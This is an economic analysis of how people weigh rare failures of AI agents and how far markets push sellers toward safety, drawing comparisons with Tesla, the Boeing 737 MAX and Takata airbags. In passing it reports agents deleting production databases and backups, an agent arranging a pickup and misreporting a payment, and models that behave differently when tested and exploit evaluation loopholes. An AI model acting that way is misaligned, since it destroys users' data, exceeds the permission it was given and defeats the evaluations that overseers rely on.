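| After a failure | 2 | $20.00 | $2.83 | Use with checks | $3.17 |
| After a more frightening failure | 6 | $60.00 | $6.83 | Stop using | $0 |

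The new user overestimates the danger but still makes a good choice, because checking makes the agent seem safe enough to try. When w falls below about 0.09, the user stops checking, and using the agent becomes a bad choice even though the agent hasn't changed.

If a failure raises w to 2, this user goes back to checking and may later relax again. If it raises w to 6, they give up the agent altogether. They then no longer have the trouble-free tasks that reduced their fear the first time, so they could stay away much longer than they would have kept checking.

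A different user could follow the same path for good reasons. If the agent had really become a hundred times safer by the third stage, the average loss without checks would be 10 cents, and an 83-cent check would waste money. The path in the table is a mistake only because p stays the same throughout.

### How quickly people start

If the projection is right, people who know agents mainly from warnings are likely to hold back or start with tasks where little can go wrong. Surveys give this some support. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26% of 1,442 Australian adults would consider using a personal agent and 51% would not. Half would not let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking with them first. The most acceptable task was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow.

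People appear far more willing in other surveys. MediaPost's *69% Of Americans Open To AI Purchasing On Their Behalf* (2026) takes its figure from Croud, a marketing agency. Being "open to" a purchase commits a person to very little, and they may still want to approve it. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) covers research by the consultancy Accenture in which 74% said they trusted a personal agent more than their best friend. Only one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without approval, which is closer to the choice the rule describes.

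Uptake has been faster than I would have expected from the projection. Meta released Muse, an agent that can browse the web, send emails and book travel, on 8 September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up by 21 October. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to arrange higher credit limits with the payment company Stripe. The average doesn't show how many people bought anything, so a small group booking expensive trips could account for much of the spending.

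Ten million is less than 3% of the population of the two countries, so Muse could have spread quickly among people who weren't afraid of it while most others stayed away. A prediction of "slow adoption" isn't much use if it fits both of those outcomes. A better test is whether growth slows once the people willing to use such agents have joined. If a quarter of North American adults were using them within a year, with no new protection against losses, the projection would be wrong about how strongly warnings hold people back.

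Setting up an account is also less of a commitment than using it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Muse is free for ordinary use, so people can try it without deciding that it is worth paying for.

OpenAI's Dots are a weaker test because OpenAI restricted access to them. Dots are agents within ChatGPT that can send emails or make purchases if the user connects the necessary accounts. At first, individuals could get them only on a $100-a-month plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the launch was limited because of the computing power Dots need and because OpenAI wanted to learn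 how people use them, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. The price may have put off many people who didn't use Dots this autumn, whatever they thought of the risk.

We may learn more from which tasks people give to agents first than from how many people use them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, predicts that agents will gain ground first where people already hire human agents, such as in property and job searches. The stakes in these markets are high, which should discourage people who fear a bad failure, but help is also especially valuable there. Such people may still use agents early in these markets if they can let an agent search without letting it commit them to anything. An agent that only looks for apartments can save days of work without being able to sign a lease. If people let agents complete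 house purchases before they let them order groceries, this report's projection would have the order wrong.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to take on work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. An agent that replaces a careless employee may add little risk, because the employee would have made mistakes too, but every failure on a new task is an additional one. The benefit may also be small, since the user had not thought the task worth doing by hand. People who forget this could give agents many low-value tasks, each with a small chance of disaster.

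### What users hand over once they start

Users who have had no trouble with an agent will probably soon give it more access and check it less. Consistent with this, Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) describes the same gradual process among consumers, who hand over control "one key at a time". Experience with AI helps predict who is ready to do this first, although people who trusted AI from the start may also have used it more.

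The work people delegate is also growing in value. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The average estimated cost of having the same task done on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in this work are more likely to reach a live system.

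Neither change proves that people became complacent. The models improved during those months, and the mix of users may have changed. Giving a capable assistant more to do can also be a sign of skill. Experts set off about 12 actions with each prompt, compared with five for novices, and Anthropic found that experts' sessions succeeded more often.

Users sometimes give an agent more permission than they realise. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, used Muse for a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the agent agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. Robb had turned on a standing setting for Marketplace messages but expected to approve any visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace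 Replies* (2026). He was out when the buyer arrived. His w may have been reasonable for the permission he thought he had given.

Sellers also decide how much users can delegate to agents. Ortiz reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords, but American subscribers approve purchases through a feature called Wallet. If OpenAI removed this approval step, spending without approval would rise even if customers' views of the risk stayed the same.

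To test the prediction, a seller could follow the same accounts from their first day and record when each user connects an email account, adds a payment card or turns off approval. Users should expand the agent's permissions fastest in the first trouble-free weeks. The prediction would be wrong if most people kept the limits they started with. A change of model would help separate learning from complacency, because a careful user has a reason to check an unfamiliar model more closely for a while.

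### After a loss

Users who suffer a large loss will probably supervise agents more closely or stop using them, while those who have had no trouble will probably carry on much as before. Current evidence mostly concerns smaller problems. When Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of theirs without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. That fits the idea that people who have had few good experiences with a tool give up more easily, but novices may also be less able to fix the problem.

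Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again. This suggests the opposite, but their sample would have missed anyone who left.

Small, repairable losses should have little effect on demand. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary of a reporter's article, describes how Muse wrongly reported that a hotel payment had failed and then turned out to have booked twice. Hotel staff cancelled one room, which saved the reporter $408 before taxes and fees. After an error like this, a user could sensibly check bookings and keep delegating everything else.

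A proper test would compare users who had a serious failure with similar users who did the same work without one. It should run for months, because Erev found that people were not most cautious immediately after a loss. If both groups supervised their agents equally closely and stopped using them at the same rate, the prediction would be wrong.

### When somebody else pays

The rule predicts that people will use agents more and supervise them less when someone else bears part of the loss. For shopping agents, that could depend on whether a bank or the agent's seller refunds mistakes. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). It would then struggle to tell whether the agent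 made a mistake or the customer regrets the purchase.

This uncertainty may explain some of the reluctance to let agents spend money. Bacudo reports that 65% of baby boomers in the SEON survey were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details, compared with 34% of millennials. Older people may have more to lose, less experience with agents or less confidence that they would get a refund.

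A bank could test the prediction by promising a random half of its customers refunds for agents' mistakes. If both halves spent the same amount through agents, either the user's share of the loss matters less than the rule implies or customers didn't believe the promise. Muse's rapid growth doesn't test the prediction, because its users may expect refunds or may not have thought about who would pay for mistakes.

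### Why companies are different

A large company can learn about rare failures much sooner than an individual. If 1,000 employees each give an agent ten tasks on each of 250 working days, the company runs 2.5 million tasks a year. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it can expect about 250 failures. A company with ten employees can expect two or three, and a person working alone can expect one every four years. Large companies are therefore likely to weigh failures more accurately, provided that employees report them. An employee who let an agent delete a client's files may prefer to restore them without telling anyone. News of incidents such as those at PocketOS and Replit can't replace a company's own records, because nobody knows how many comparable tasks ended well.

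Within a company, the person who benefits from an agent may not bear most of the loss when it fails. Suppose an agent makes an employee's work easier by an amount worth $5 per task, and the employee expects to bear 1% of a $100,000 loss, through embarrassment or the chance of dismissal. The employee's average loss is 10 cents per task. Even with a w of 17, that feels like $1.70, so the employee uses the agent. The employer bears the other $9.90 of the average loss. An employee who knows the true failure rate can therefore still make a choice that is bad for the company.

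Someone can reasonably use a tool they distrust if their employer pays for its mistakes. This may be one reason developers use AI tools more while trusting them less. They may also use the tools because they can check the code, or because their managers expect them to.

Agents are also spreading beyond programmers. Anthropic found that managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software jobs. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. A manager may therefore choose a sensible goal and leave the dangerous part of the work to the agent. Anthropic inferred people's jobs from their sessions, so the data don't show which companies approved the tool.

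A seller's default settings can also affect which companies have access to an agent. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Dots would be on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, so an administrator who does nothing allows them. A count of companies with access to Dots would therefore include some that had never compared the benefit with the risk.

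Security staff may restrict the use of agents because their incentives are the reverse of an employee's. They get blamed for a stolen database but gain little when a colleague finishes early. If b is zero for them, they will refuse an agent with any failure rate, even one that would benefit the company. Gartner's warning that OpenClaw's risks are "unacceptable" may be good advice for most firms, but a security team has reason to follow such a warning even when the agent's benefits to the firm outweigh its risks.

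They can do more good by limiting an agent's access. An agent with permission to read a live database but not to change it can't delete its records, however carelessly an employee uses the agent. This reduces L without requiring anyone to read more prompts, but an agent that can read customers' records may still leak them.

Contracts can restrain the use of agents or encourage it. A client may forbid a supplier from giving agents access to its data, or make the supplier liable for any damage. An agreement with the agent's seller can encourage use by shifting some of the loss to the seller. If the seller accepts 80% of a $100,000 loss, the company's average cost falls from $10 to $2 per task, which is less than the $5 benefit, so using the agent becomes worthwhile. A refund limited to a year's fees of $2,400 would leave the company with almost the whole loss.

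An insurer can replace a rare, large loss with a regular bill that managers notice. If it charged $12 per task to cover the $10 average loss and its own costs, a company would have little reason to run an agent that saves $5. A fixed annual premium would discourage risky tasks less, because running one more would add nothing to the bill. The insurer could also require backups or human approval of deletions, or refuse to cover agents at all. Companies whose policies have such terms should use agents more cautiously than similar companies without them. If they don't, either nobody is enforcing the terms or the people choosing the tools don't know about them.

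### Where the comparison with cars fails

Drivers and users of agents can both relax as a system keeps working, but evidence from driver assistance may be misleading about agents for several reasons. One is that agents can change quickly. Tesla also updates its software, but Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began sending different Dots tasks to different models, then released two new models within weeks. A long record of success may therefore come from an agent the user no longer has.

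Apparent underweighting can be reasonable when an agent has improved since its failure rate was published. If the published rate was 1 in 10,000 and the agent now fails half as often, a user with a w of 0.5 is weighting the current risk correctly. But people may also respond to a better agent by giving it more valuable work. If the failure rate halves and the average loss per failure doubles, their expected loss is unchanged.

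Agents also face people who are trying to make them fail. A thief can study how a shopping agent works and write a web page to trick it. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to have more incentive to exploit agents as agents become more important in markets. The failure rate could therefore rise as agents become popular, and years of safe use would be poor evidence that an agent could withstand a new attack.

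An agent can leak a password without anyone knowing, whereas a driver almost always notices a serious crash. The rule predicts that users will become cautious again only after losses they discover. If most serious failures stay hidden, people may keep giving agents wider permissions while the damage grows, and records of users' behaviour will look the same as if the agents were safe.

Other differences make agents easier to justify. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, and a hotel can cancel a second room, but nobody can reverse a death. If a reliable backup cut the loss from $100,000 to $2,000, the average cost would fall from $10 to 20 cents per task, and the user could sensibly accept the risk without checking. But the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups too, so the backup has to be kept where the agent can't delete it.

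Agents also seldom put their users in physical danger. This probably makes them less frightening than driverless cars, and may help explain why Muse spread faster than the projection suggests. It also makes it easier to shift losses away from the user. A bank can return stolen money in full, but an insurer that pays for a crash can't undo the driver's injuries. Refunds and liability rules could therefore affect demand for agents much more than demand for driver assistance.

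## Whether buyers notice and punish rare failures

If users stay relaxed until they experience a failure, their choices may put little pressure on sellers to prevent failures. Economists call this pressure "market discipline". Customers exert it when they pay more for a safer product, pay less for a dangerous one or leave, but this depends on their knowing which product is safer. Rasmusen (2019), in *Asymmetric Information*, points out that the usual argument for competition assumes they know this. Someone who uses a tool that fails once in 10,000 tasks can't learn this from experience, and people who hear about a danger in other ways often do little about it.

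### How many uses it takes to know

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without a catastrophic failure. If its true failure rate is p and each task is independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

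p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a user needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure, which takes 12 years at ten tasks per working day. If one task fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 tasks. In the earlier example, 1,800 tasks without a failure were enough to justify using the tool, but only because the user already knew it had one of two failure rates.

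The seller can learn much faster. If a million users each give the agent 1,000 tasks a year, it will fail about 100,000 times a year, yet about 90% of the users will see no failure. Across all users, the agent completes 30,000 tasks every 16 minutes, so the seller could estimate the failure rate within a day if it finds out about the failures. From its own records, the seller may be able to tell that the agent deleted some files but not whether the customer wanted them deleted.

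Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, did similar calculations for driverless cars. They used the death, injury and crash rates of American drivers in 2013 and worked out how far the cars would have to drive to show each of the following with 95% confidence:

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
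| No more than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Ordinary crashes happen often enough to count in a reasonable time, but a low crash rate is only indirect evidence of a low death rate.

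*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's method uses a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the approximation, and hardly affects the 11 billion, since the cars would kill about 100 people over that distance. But the objection is right about much safer cars. For a car that killed 90% fewer people than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, which must be too low, because even cars that killed no one would have to drive 275 million.

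By the same formula, it would take about 1.2 million tasks to show that one agent fails 20% less often than a rival known to fail once in 10,000 tasks. A company whose 1,000 employees each give the agent ten tasks a day could run that many in six months, but one person working at the same pace would need nearly 500 years.

Large fleets can cover the necessary distance faster than RAND's 100 cars could. In 2025, Tesla's customers drove 275 million miles on Full Self-Driving about every 24 days. But the safety record over those miles reflects the driver as well as the car, and because Tesla updates the software, the miles may not all test the same version.

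An update restarts the count, because the record belongs to a version that customers no longer use. If a seller changes its agent every month, a customer who gives it 200 tasks a month can show at most that the current version fails less than once in 67 tasks. A full restart is too strict when an update changes very little, but customers usually can't tell which updates those are. Kalra and Paddock found that confirming a change in a car's safety would take many millions of miles of driving.

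An older version's record can prove little about a newer one. Decades of flights on earlier Boeing 737s never tested MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Boeing put larger engines on an existing airliner and used MCAS to compensate for their effect on handling. Regulators certified the plane as a variant of the old one, which saved airlines the cost of simulator training. When a sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

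### How passengers reacted to the 737 MAX

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 Max in March 2019. In a survey covered by Travel Market Report, one in four leisure travellers said they would definitely avoid the plane when it returned. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, discussed two later polls in RealClearMarkets' *When Boeing's 737 Max Returns to the Skies* (2020). In one, only 20% of Americans who had heard of the controversy said they would readily board the plane. In the other, by Boeing, more than 40% of potential travellers said they planned to avoid it.

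Barnett doubted that they would. In 2017, after security officers dragged a passenger off a United Airlines flight, 44% of people who knew of the incident said they would pay 30% more and accept a stop to avoid flying United. Any boycott was too small to detect, and United's traffic and profits rose. Passengers did avoid an earlier airliner, the DC-10, after fatal crashes in 1979 and 1989, but each time the effect had nearly disappeared within about six months.

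*A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* (Zhang, 2020) tested Barnett's prediction with bookings. American Airlines planned to switch five of its 12 daily flights from Miami to New York's LaGuardia airport to the MAX on 18 August 2020. Zhang used online seat maps to count the seats taken on those five flights in the two weeks before and after that date. The average was 29.6 seats before the switch and 29.0 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second comparison, on an Air Canada route, also found no significant avoidance.

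This is weak evidence that passengers didn't care. Zhang collected the American Airlines data on 1 March, more than five months before the flights, so it covers only people who book early. After adjusting for price, departure time and day of the week, Zhang found that the MAX flights had 1.7 fewer seats taken, or about 6%, a result close to statistical significance. The study was too small to rule out a boycott of that size, which could matter to an airline.

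The 737 MAX returned to service in December 2020 with the Brazilian airline Gol. Four weeks later, The Independent reported no apparent resistance among passengers, and Gol's planes were 81% full. But that figure included older 737s, and full planes don't prove that nobody objected. As Barnett points out, airlines' pricing systems cut fares when demand is weak. If an airline has to take $10 off every ticket to fill a 180-seat MAX, passengers' reluctance costs it $1,800 even though no seat is empty.

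We can't measure this penalty from fares during the grounding, because airlines also had fewer planes to fly. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro Sarmiento, 2024) found that Southwest, the most affected U.S. airline, raised average fares by 1.7% on routes where it had used the MAX. The shortage of seats pushed fares up, which could have offset any drop caused by passengers staying away.

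Passengers reacted visibly again in January 2024, after a panel fell off a different version of the MAX in flight. The travel website Kayak lets people exclude the plane from their searches, and use of this filter rose to 15 times its typical level within days (McCarthy, 2024, *Why a Boeing 737 Max filter on Kayak spiked in usage*). Alaska Airlines, which had operated the flight, lost a few sales and expected the effect to last only a few weeks (Fortune, 2024). Neither report shows how many passengers switched to a different plane to avoid the MAX.

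### Why so few passengers avoided the plane

Many people didn't know enough to avoid the MAX. Two months after the second crash, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only about half of American adults were familiar with the crashes, and only 43% could identify the plane (Global News, *Low ticket prices more important than make of plane*, 2019). An analyst at the research company J.D. Power told Travel Weekly that "the vast majority of passengers have no idea what aircraft they are getting on". Zhang couldn't study Southwest, because the airline didn't show which flights would use the MAX.

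Those who did know often faced a cost. Price was still the most important factor in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Fortune (2019) described passengers who wanted to change planes just after the second crash, when airlines were still charging their usual fees. One passenger would have paid nearly three times the price of her original ticket. Using a search filter is free, which may be why the response on Kayak was so strong.

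Passengers also had good reason to avoid the plane while it was dangerous and return after a credible repair. Barnett expected little resistance because experts around the world were examining the plane, and regulators would let it fly only when they agreed that Boeing had fixed the problem. He contrasts this with a fatal engine explosion on a Southwest flight in 2018, after which passengers could fear another at any time. Southwest estimated that the accident cost it $100 million in revenue.

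But a penalty makes a seller more careful only if the seller expects it before the failure. Evidence from other crashes suggests this penalty is small. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found little or no loss of demand after crashes before the US deregulated its airlines, and only weak signs of a loss after later ones. Airlines' share prices fell, but by little compared with the total cost to society. For Boeing, the largest interruption came from regulators, who grounded the MAX for 20 months whether or not passengers were willing to fly on it.

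Passengers may also punish the wrong company, because they buy tickets from airlines rather than from Boeing. Barnett notes that someone who refuses to fly on a MAX may well end up on another Boeing. A customer who switches AI agents could likewise end up with the same underlying model.

### Why cars with dangerous airbags stayed on the road

Passengers returned to a plane that regulators had declared safe, but many car owners kept driving with an unrepaired defect. Airbags made by Takata can explode when they inflate. Car Dealership Guy, a trade publication, reports that they have killed 28 people in the United States and injured 400. Twelve years after the national recall began, more than 4.8 million of the over 40 million affected vehicles still had their original airbags, even though the repair is free.

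The Takata recall was a success by the standards of car recalls. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, and about 87% for cars up to three years old. Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) reported 79% completion for the main groups of Takata vehicles, while recalls of similarly old cars usually levelled off at around 60%. Buretta was the recall's independent monitor and had helped design the campaign he was assessing.

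Not all owners of the 4.8 million vehicles read a warning and ignored it. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices. Once a Takata recall passed 60% completion, registration records were wrong for about half of the remaining vehicles, because the cars had been sold or the owners had moved. People who did get a letter could be confused by it or suspect a trick, according to the consultancy Stout's summary of the monitor's findings.

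Inconvenience mattered too. NHTSA describes cases in which repairs doubled after dealers received better incentives and offered free towing or repairs at the owner's home. Some owners had to wait because NHTSA released parts in stages, starting with the most dangerous vehicles. The decline in unrepaired vehicles overstates how many owners eventually acted, because some of those vehicles left the road without being repaired. Olsen's *Thousands of Takata vehicles no longer in operation* reports more than 118,000 of these in the year to June 2025, including some that had been scrapped or taken abroad.

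For an average owner, putting off the repair may not have been a bad decision. With 28 deaths among 40 million vehicles, the risk of death was about 1 in 1.4 million per vehicle over the whole period. At a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million, removing that risk is worth about $10. Repairs kept the death toll down, so the risk was higher for an owner who never had the work done, but removing even ten times the risk would be worth only about $100. Someone who would lose half a day's pay at the dealership could reasonably wait.

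The average is misleading for the oldest airbags, which were the most dangerous. NHTSA and manufacturers told owners of some of these vehicles not to drive until the repair was done. The repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under such a warning rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October, according to NHTSA. The warning probably helped, though more parts and better outreach may also have contributed. But many vehicles remained unrepaired, and in August 2024 Ford and Mazda issued "Do Not Drive" warnings for more than 457,000 of them, as CollisionWeek (2024) reported.

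### After an AI agent's failure

Customers of an AI agent can usually cancel within a month, so inconvenience should be less of a barrier to leaving than it was for passengers and car owners. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database in July 2025. The incident was widely publicised, so it could be a good test, but there is little public evidence of what Replit's other customers did next. Total sales would not reveal it, because growth can hide the losses. If an agent's customer base would otherwise grow by 10% in a month and a publicised failure drives away 5% of its customers, the total still rises by 4.5%.

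A better test would measure how customer renewals changed after the incident and compare that with the change at a similar service. It should also check whether customers who stayed started keeping separate backups or restricting what the agent could do. Customers who take these precautions have responded to the failure, but the seller loses no money.

Leaving an agent after a failure could even be a mistake. Suppose one agent has deleted one database in 10 million tasks, while a rival has deleted none in 10,000. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 2 million for the first agent and, by the rule of three, 1 in 3,300 for the second, so the first has a much better record despite the bad headline. If customers judge agents by publicised failures alone, they will tend to punish the most widely used one and reward those with too few users to have failed yet.

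### Why sellers provide too little reliability

In 1977 the economist Michael Spence modelled what sellers do when buyers misjudge the chance of failure. In a simple version, many sellers compete, each can spend more to make its product safer, and the buyer bears the loss from a failure. Buyers choose the product that seems cheapest overall, so competition leads sellers to minimise

c(p) + w × p × L

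where c(p) is the cost per task of keeping the failure rate down to p, L is the loss from a failure, and w is the weight buyers give to the risk relative to its true probability. If w is 1, sellers keep spending until another dollar on safety would prevent less than a dollar of losses. If w is one quarter, they stop when another dollar would still prevent almost four dollars of losses, because buyers would value that improvement at less than a dollar.

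Suppose a failure costs $20,000, and halving the failure rate always doubles the cost of safety. With safety costs chosen so that the best failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the model gives these results:

| Buyers' weight (w) | Failure rate sellers choose | Safety cost per task | Average loss per task | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 20,000 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
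| 0.25 | 1 in 5,000 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $20.20 |

A conscientious seller can't easily escape this. If w is 0.01 and one seller offers the best product anyway, buyers see its total cost as $2.02 per task and its dangerous rival's as $0.40. The safer seller loses its customers even though its product would save them more than $16 per task.

Frightened customers get safer products, as the first row seems to suggest, but only if their fear responds to the actual failure rate. Someone who believes that every agent fails once in 100 tasks, whatever its record, may refuse to buy any but gives no seller a reason to improve. Many people who fear driverless cars may be in this position, since they can't tell which company's cars are safer.

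Spence's model also explains why sellers may not offer guarantees. A promise to repay the whole loss costs the seller $2 per task if the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks and $20 if it fails once in 1,000. A safer seller can therefore offer the guarantee for less, and buyers could use its price to judge the product without testing it. But a buyer with a w of one quarter thinks the $2 guarantee is worth only 50 cents, and will choose a cheaper agent without one. This is one argument for making sellers liable. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* finds that liability can restore the right level of safety when buyers underestimate losses.

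### Reputation, large customers and experts

A seller that expects to lose future sales has a reason to prevent failures, whatever buyers believe today. That reason is stronger when more people hear about each failure. The agent with a million users causes about 100,000 failures a year, which cost its customers $2 billion at $20,000 each. If every victim cancelled a $100-a-month subscription for a year, the seller would lose about $120 million in revenue, or 6% of what its customers lost. For the seller to lose as much as its customers do, each failure would have to drive away about 17 customers for a year. A failure reported on the evening news might drive away that many, but most failures are never reported there.

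Investors can add to the penalty. *Guilt through association* found that hostile reactions on social media to the MAX disasters affected the share prices of airlines that had no other type of plane. Their shareholders were paying partly for Boeing's design mistakes. A company that builds its whole business on one AI model could be exposed in the same way, so it has good reason to investigate the model before committing to it.

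Large customers are better able to put pressure on sellers. A company that runs 2.5 million tasks a year can measure an agent's failure rate and demand improvements in its contract. Small customers benefit if the seller then improves the product for everyone, but not if the seller gives the large customer a separate version with stricter permissions and better backups.

Other buyers can rely on people who know more than they do. American Airlines' pilots pledged not to fly the MAX until they were confident in it, and their return could reassure passengers who knew nothing about MCAS. An expert reviewer of AI agents could run 30,000 tasks on each new version, which no ordinary customer would do. Reviewers can also inspect the design, for instance by checking whether an agent can delete its own backups. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require running thousands of tasks, but it will miss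 failures that nobody thought to look for.

Pre-release tests of AI have become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An agent that behaves more carefully when it detects a test could pass all 30,000 tasks and still be dangerous in real use. Reviewers would then need records of how the agent behaved for customers, which usually only the seller has.

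An auditor with access to those records could solve this problem, if it is independent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes how Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the FAA, the American aviation regulator. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking independently, much as a user becomes complacent about an agent that has never failed.

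AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to check. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and report that most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to require some of them. These frameworks describe how companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but a customer deciding whether to trust an agent with a database needs to know how often the agent destroys one.

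Sellers of agents could compete by publishing that figure, but airlines' behaviour suggests they won't. Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it may be the most important quality of a flight. Advertising a lower crash rate could remind customers that planes crash. An agent's seller might likewise worry that announcing one deleted database per 100,000 tasks would frighten people who had never thought about the risk.

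### Incident reports and published failure rates

Requiring every seller to disclose its failures would remove some of this disadvantage. Incident reports are most useful for discovering how agents fail. If a company learns that an agent deleted another company's backups, it can move its own the same day without knowing how often this happens. Reports are much worse for comparing products, because the number of reported incidents depends on how many customers a seller has and, as with car crashes, on how carefully the seller looks for them.

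A seller can turn incidents into a failure rate, as the natalizumab programme did with cases of PML, by dividing them by the number of tasks, which it already counts for billing. Sellers would need a common definition of a failure, since otherwise they could leave out deletions that a user approved by clicking through a prompt. They should also report a separate rate for each type of work, since an overall rate can mislead for agents, as it can for cars that drive mostly on highways.

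Publishing the upper limit on the failure rate would stop new sellers from advertising a perfect record that proves very little. An agent with no failures in 3,000 tasks could claim only a rate below 1 in 1,000, while an agent with none in 3 million could claim a rate below 1 in a million. After an update, a seller could publish the new version's figure next to the old one, so customers could see how little the new version had been tested.

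It is less certain that customers would act on these figures. The earlier experiments suggest showing customers the chance of at least one disaster in a year at their own rate of use, rather than a monthly summary of successes. This figure should appear beside the price when they choose an agent. Kayak's filter and the mobile airbag repairs suggest that people respond more to a warning when it is easy to act on. The figures could also help people who never read them, if employers, insurers and reviewers used them to decide which agents to accept.

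## Losses that neither buyer nor seller pays for

A published failure rate would help buyers protect themselves, but it would do much less to protect other people. A buyer who knows exactly how often a tool fails still has little reason to pay for safety that mainly benefits strangers. If the seller doesn't have to pay for the strangers' losses either, neither of them has a financial reason to consider those losses when deciding how safe the tool should be.

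### A death in Katy

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Marta Avila, who was inside. The driver had Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, but the software may not have caused the crash. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, and it went straight on at the junction where the street ended and drivers had to turn right.

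The car's data don't show why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report in July. A Tesla executive said the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). The driver said the car was in self-driving mode. Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

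Avila's family is suing both Tesla and the driver for damages (ABC News, *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026). The family blames a defective design of the driver assistance (Stan, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, 2026).

Whoever was at fault, Avila had no part in the decision to buy or use the system. A driver deciding whether FSD is worth $99 a month will probably think about the danger to themselves and their passengers, but may give little thought to people in the houses they pass. Drivers also agree to supervise the car when they accept Tesla's terms, whereas Avila had not agreed to anything, let alone accepted the risk in exchange for a benefit.

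### What a well-informed buyer would choose

The agent in the running example saves $5 per task but causes a $100,000 loss once in 10,000 tasks. If the user's share of the loss, s, is one fifth, the user gains an average of $3 per task while other people lose an average of $8.

Suppose the seller also offers a safer version that fails once in 100,000 tasks but costs $2.50 more per task. The user knows both failure rates exactly.

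| Version | Net gain to user, per task | Average loss to others | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.00 | $8.00 | −$5.00 |
| Safer | $2.30 | $0.80 | $1.50 |

The user will choose the standard version, which is worse for society than having no agent. They already understand the odds, so a clearer warning wouldn't change their mind.

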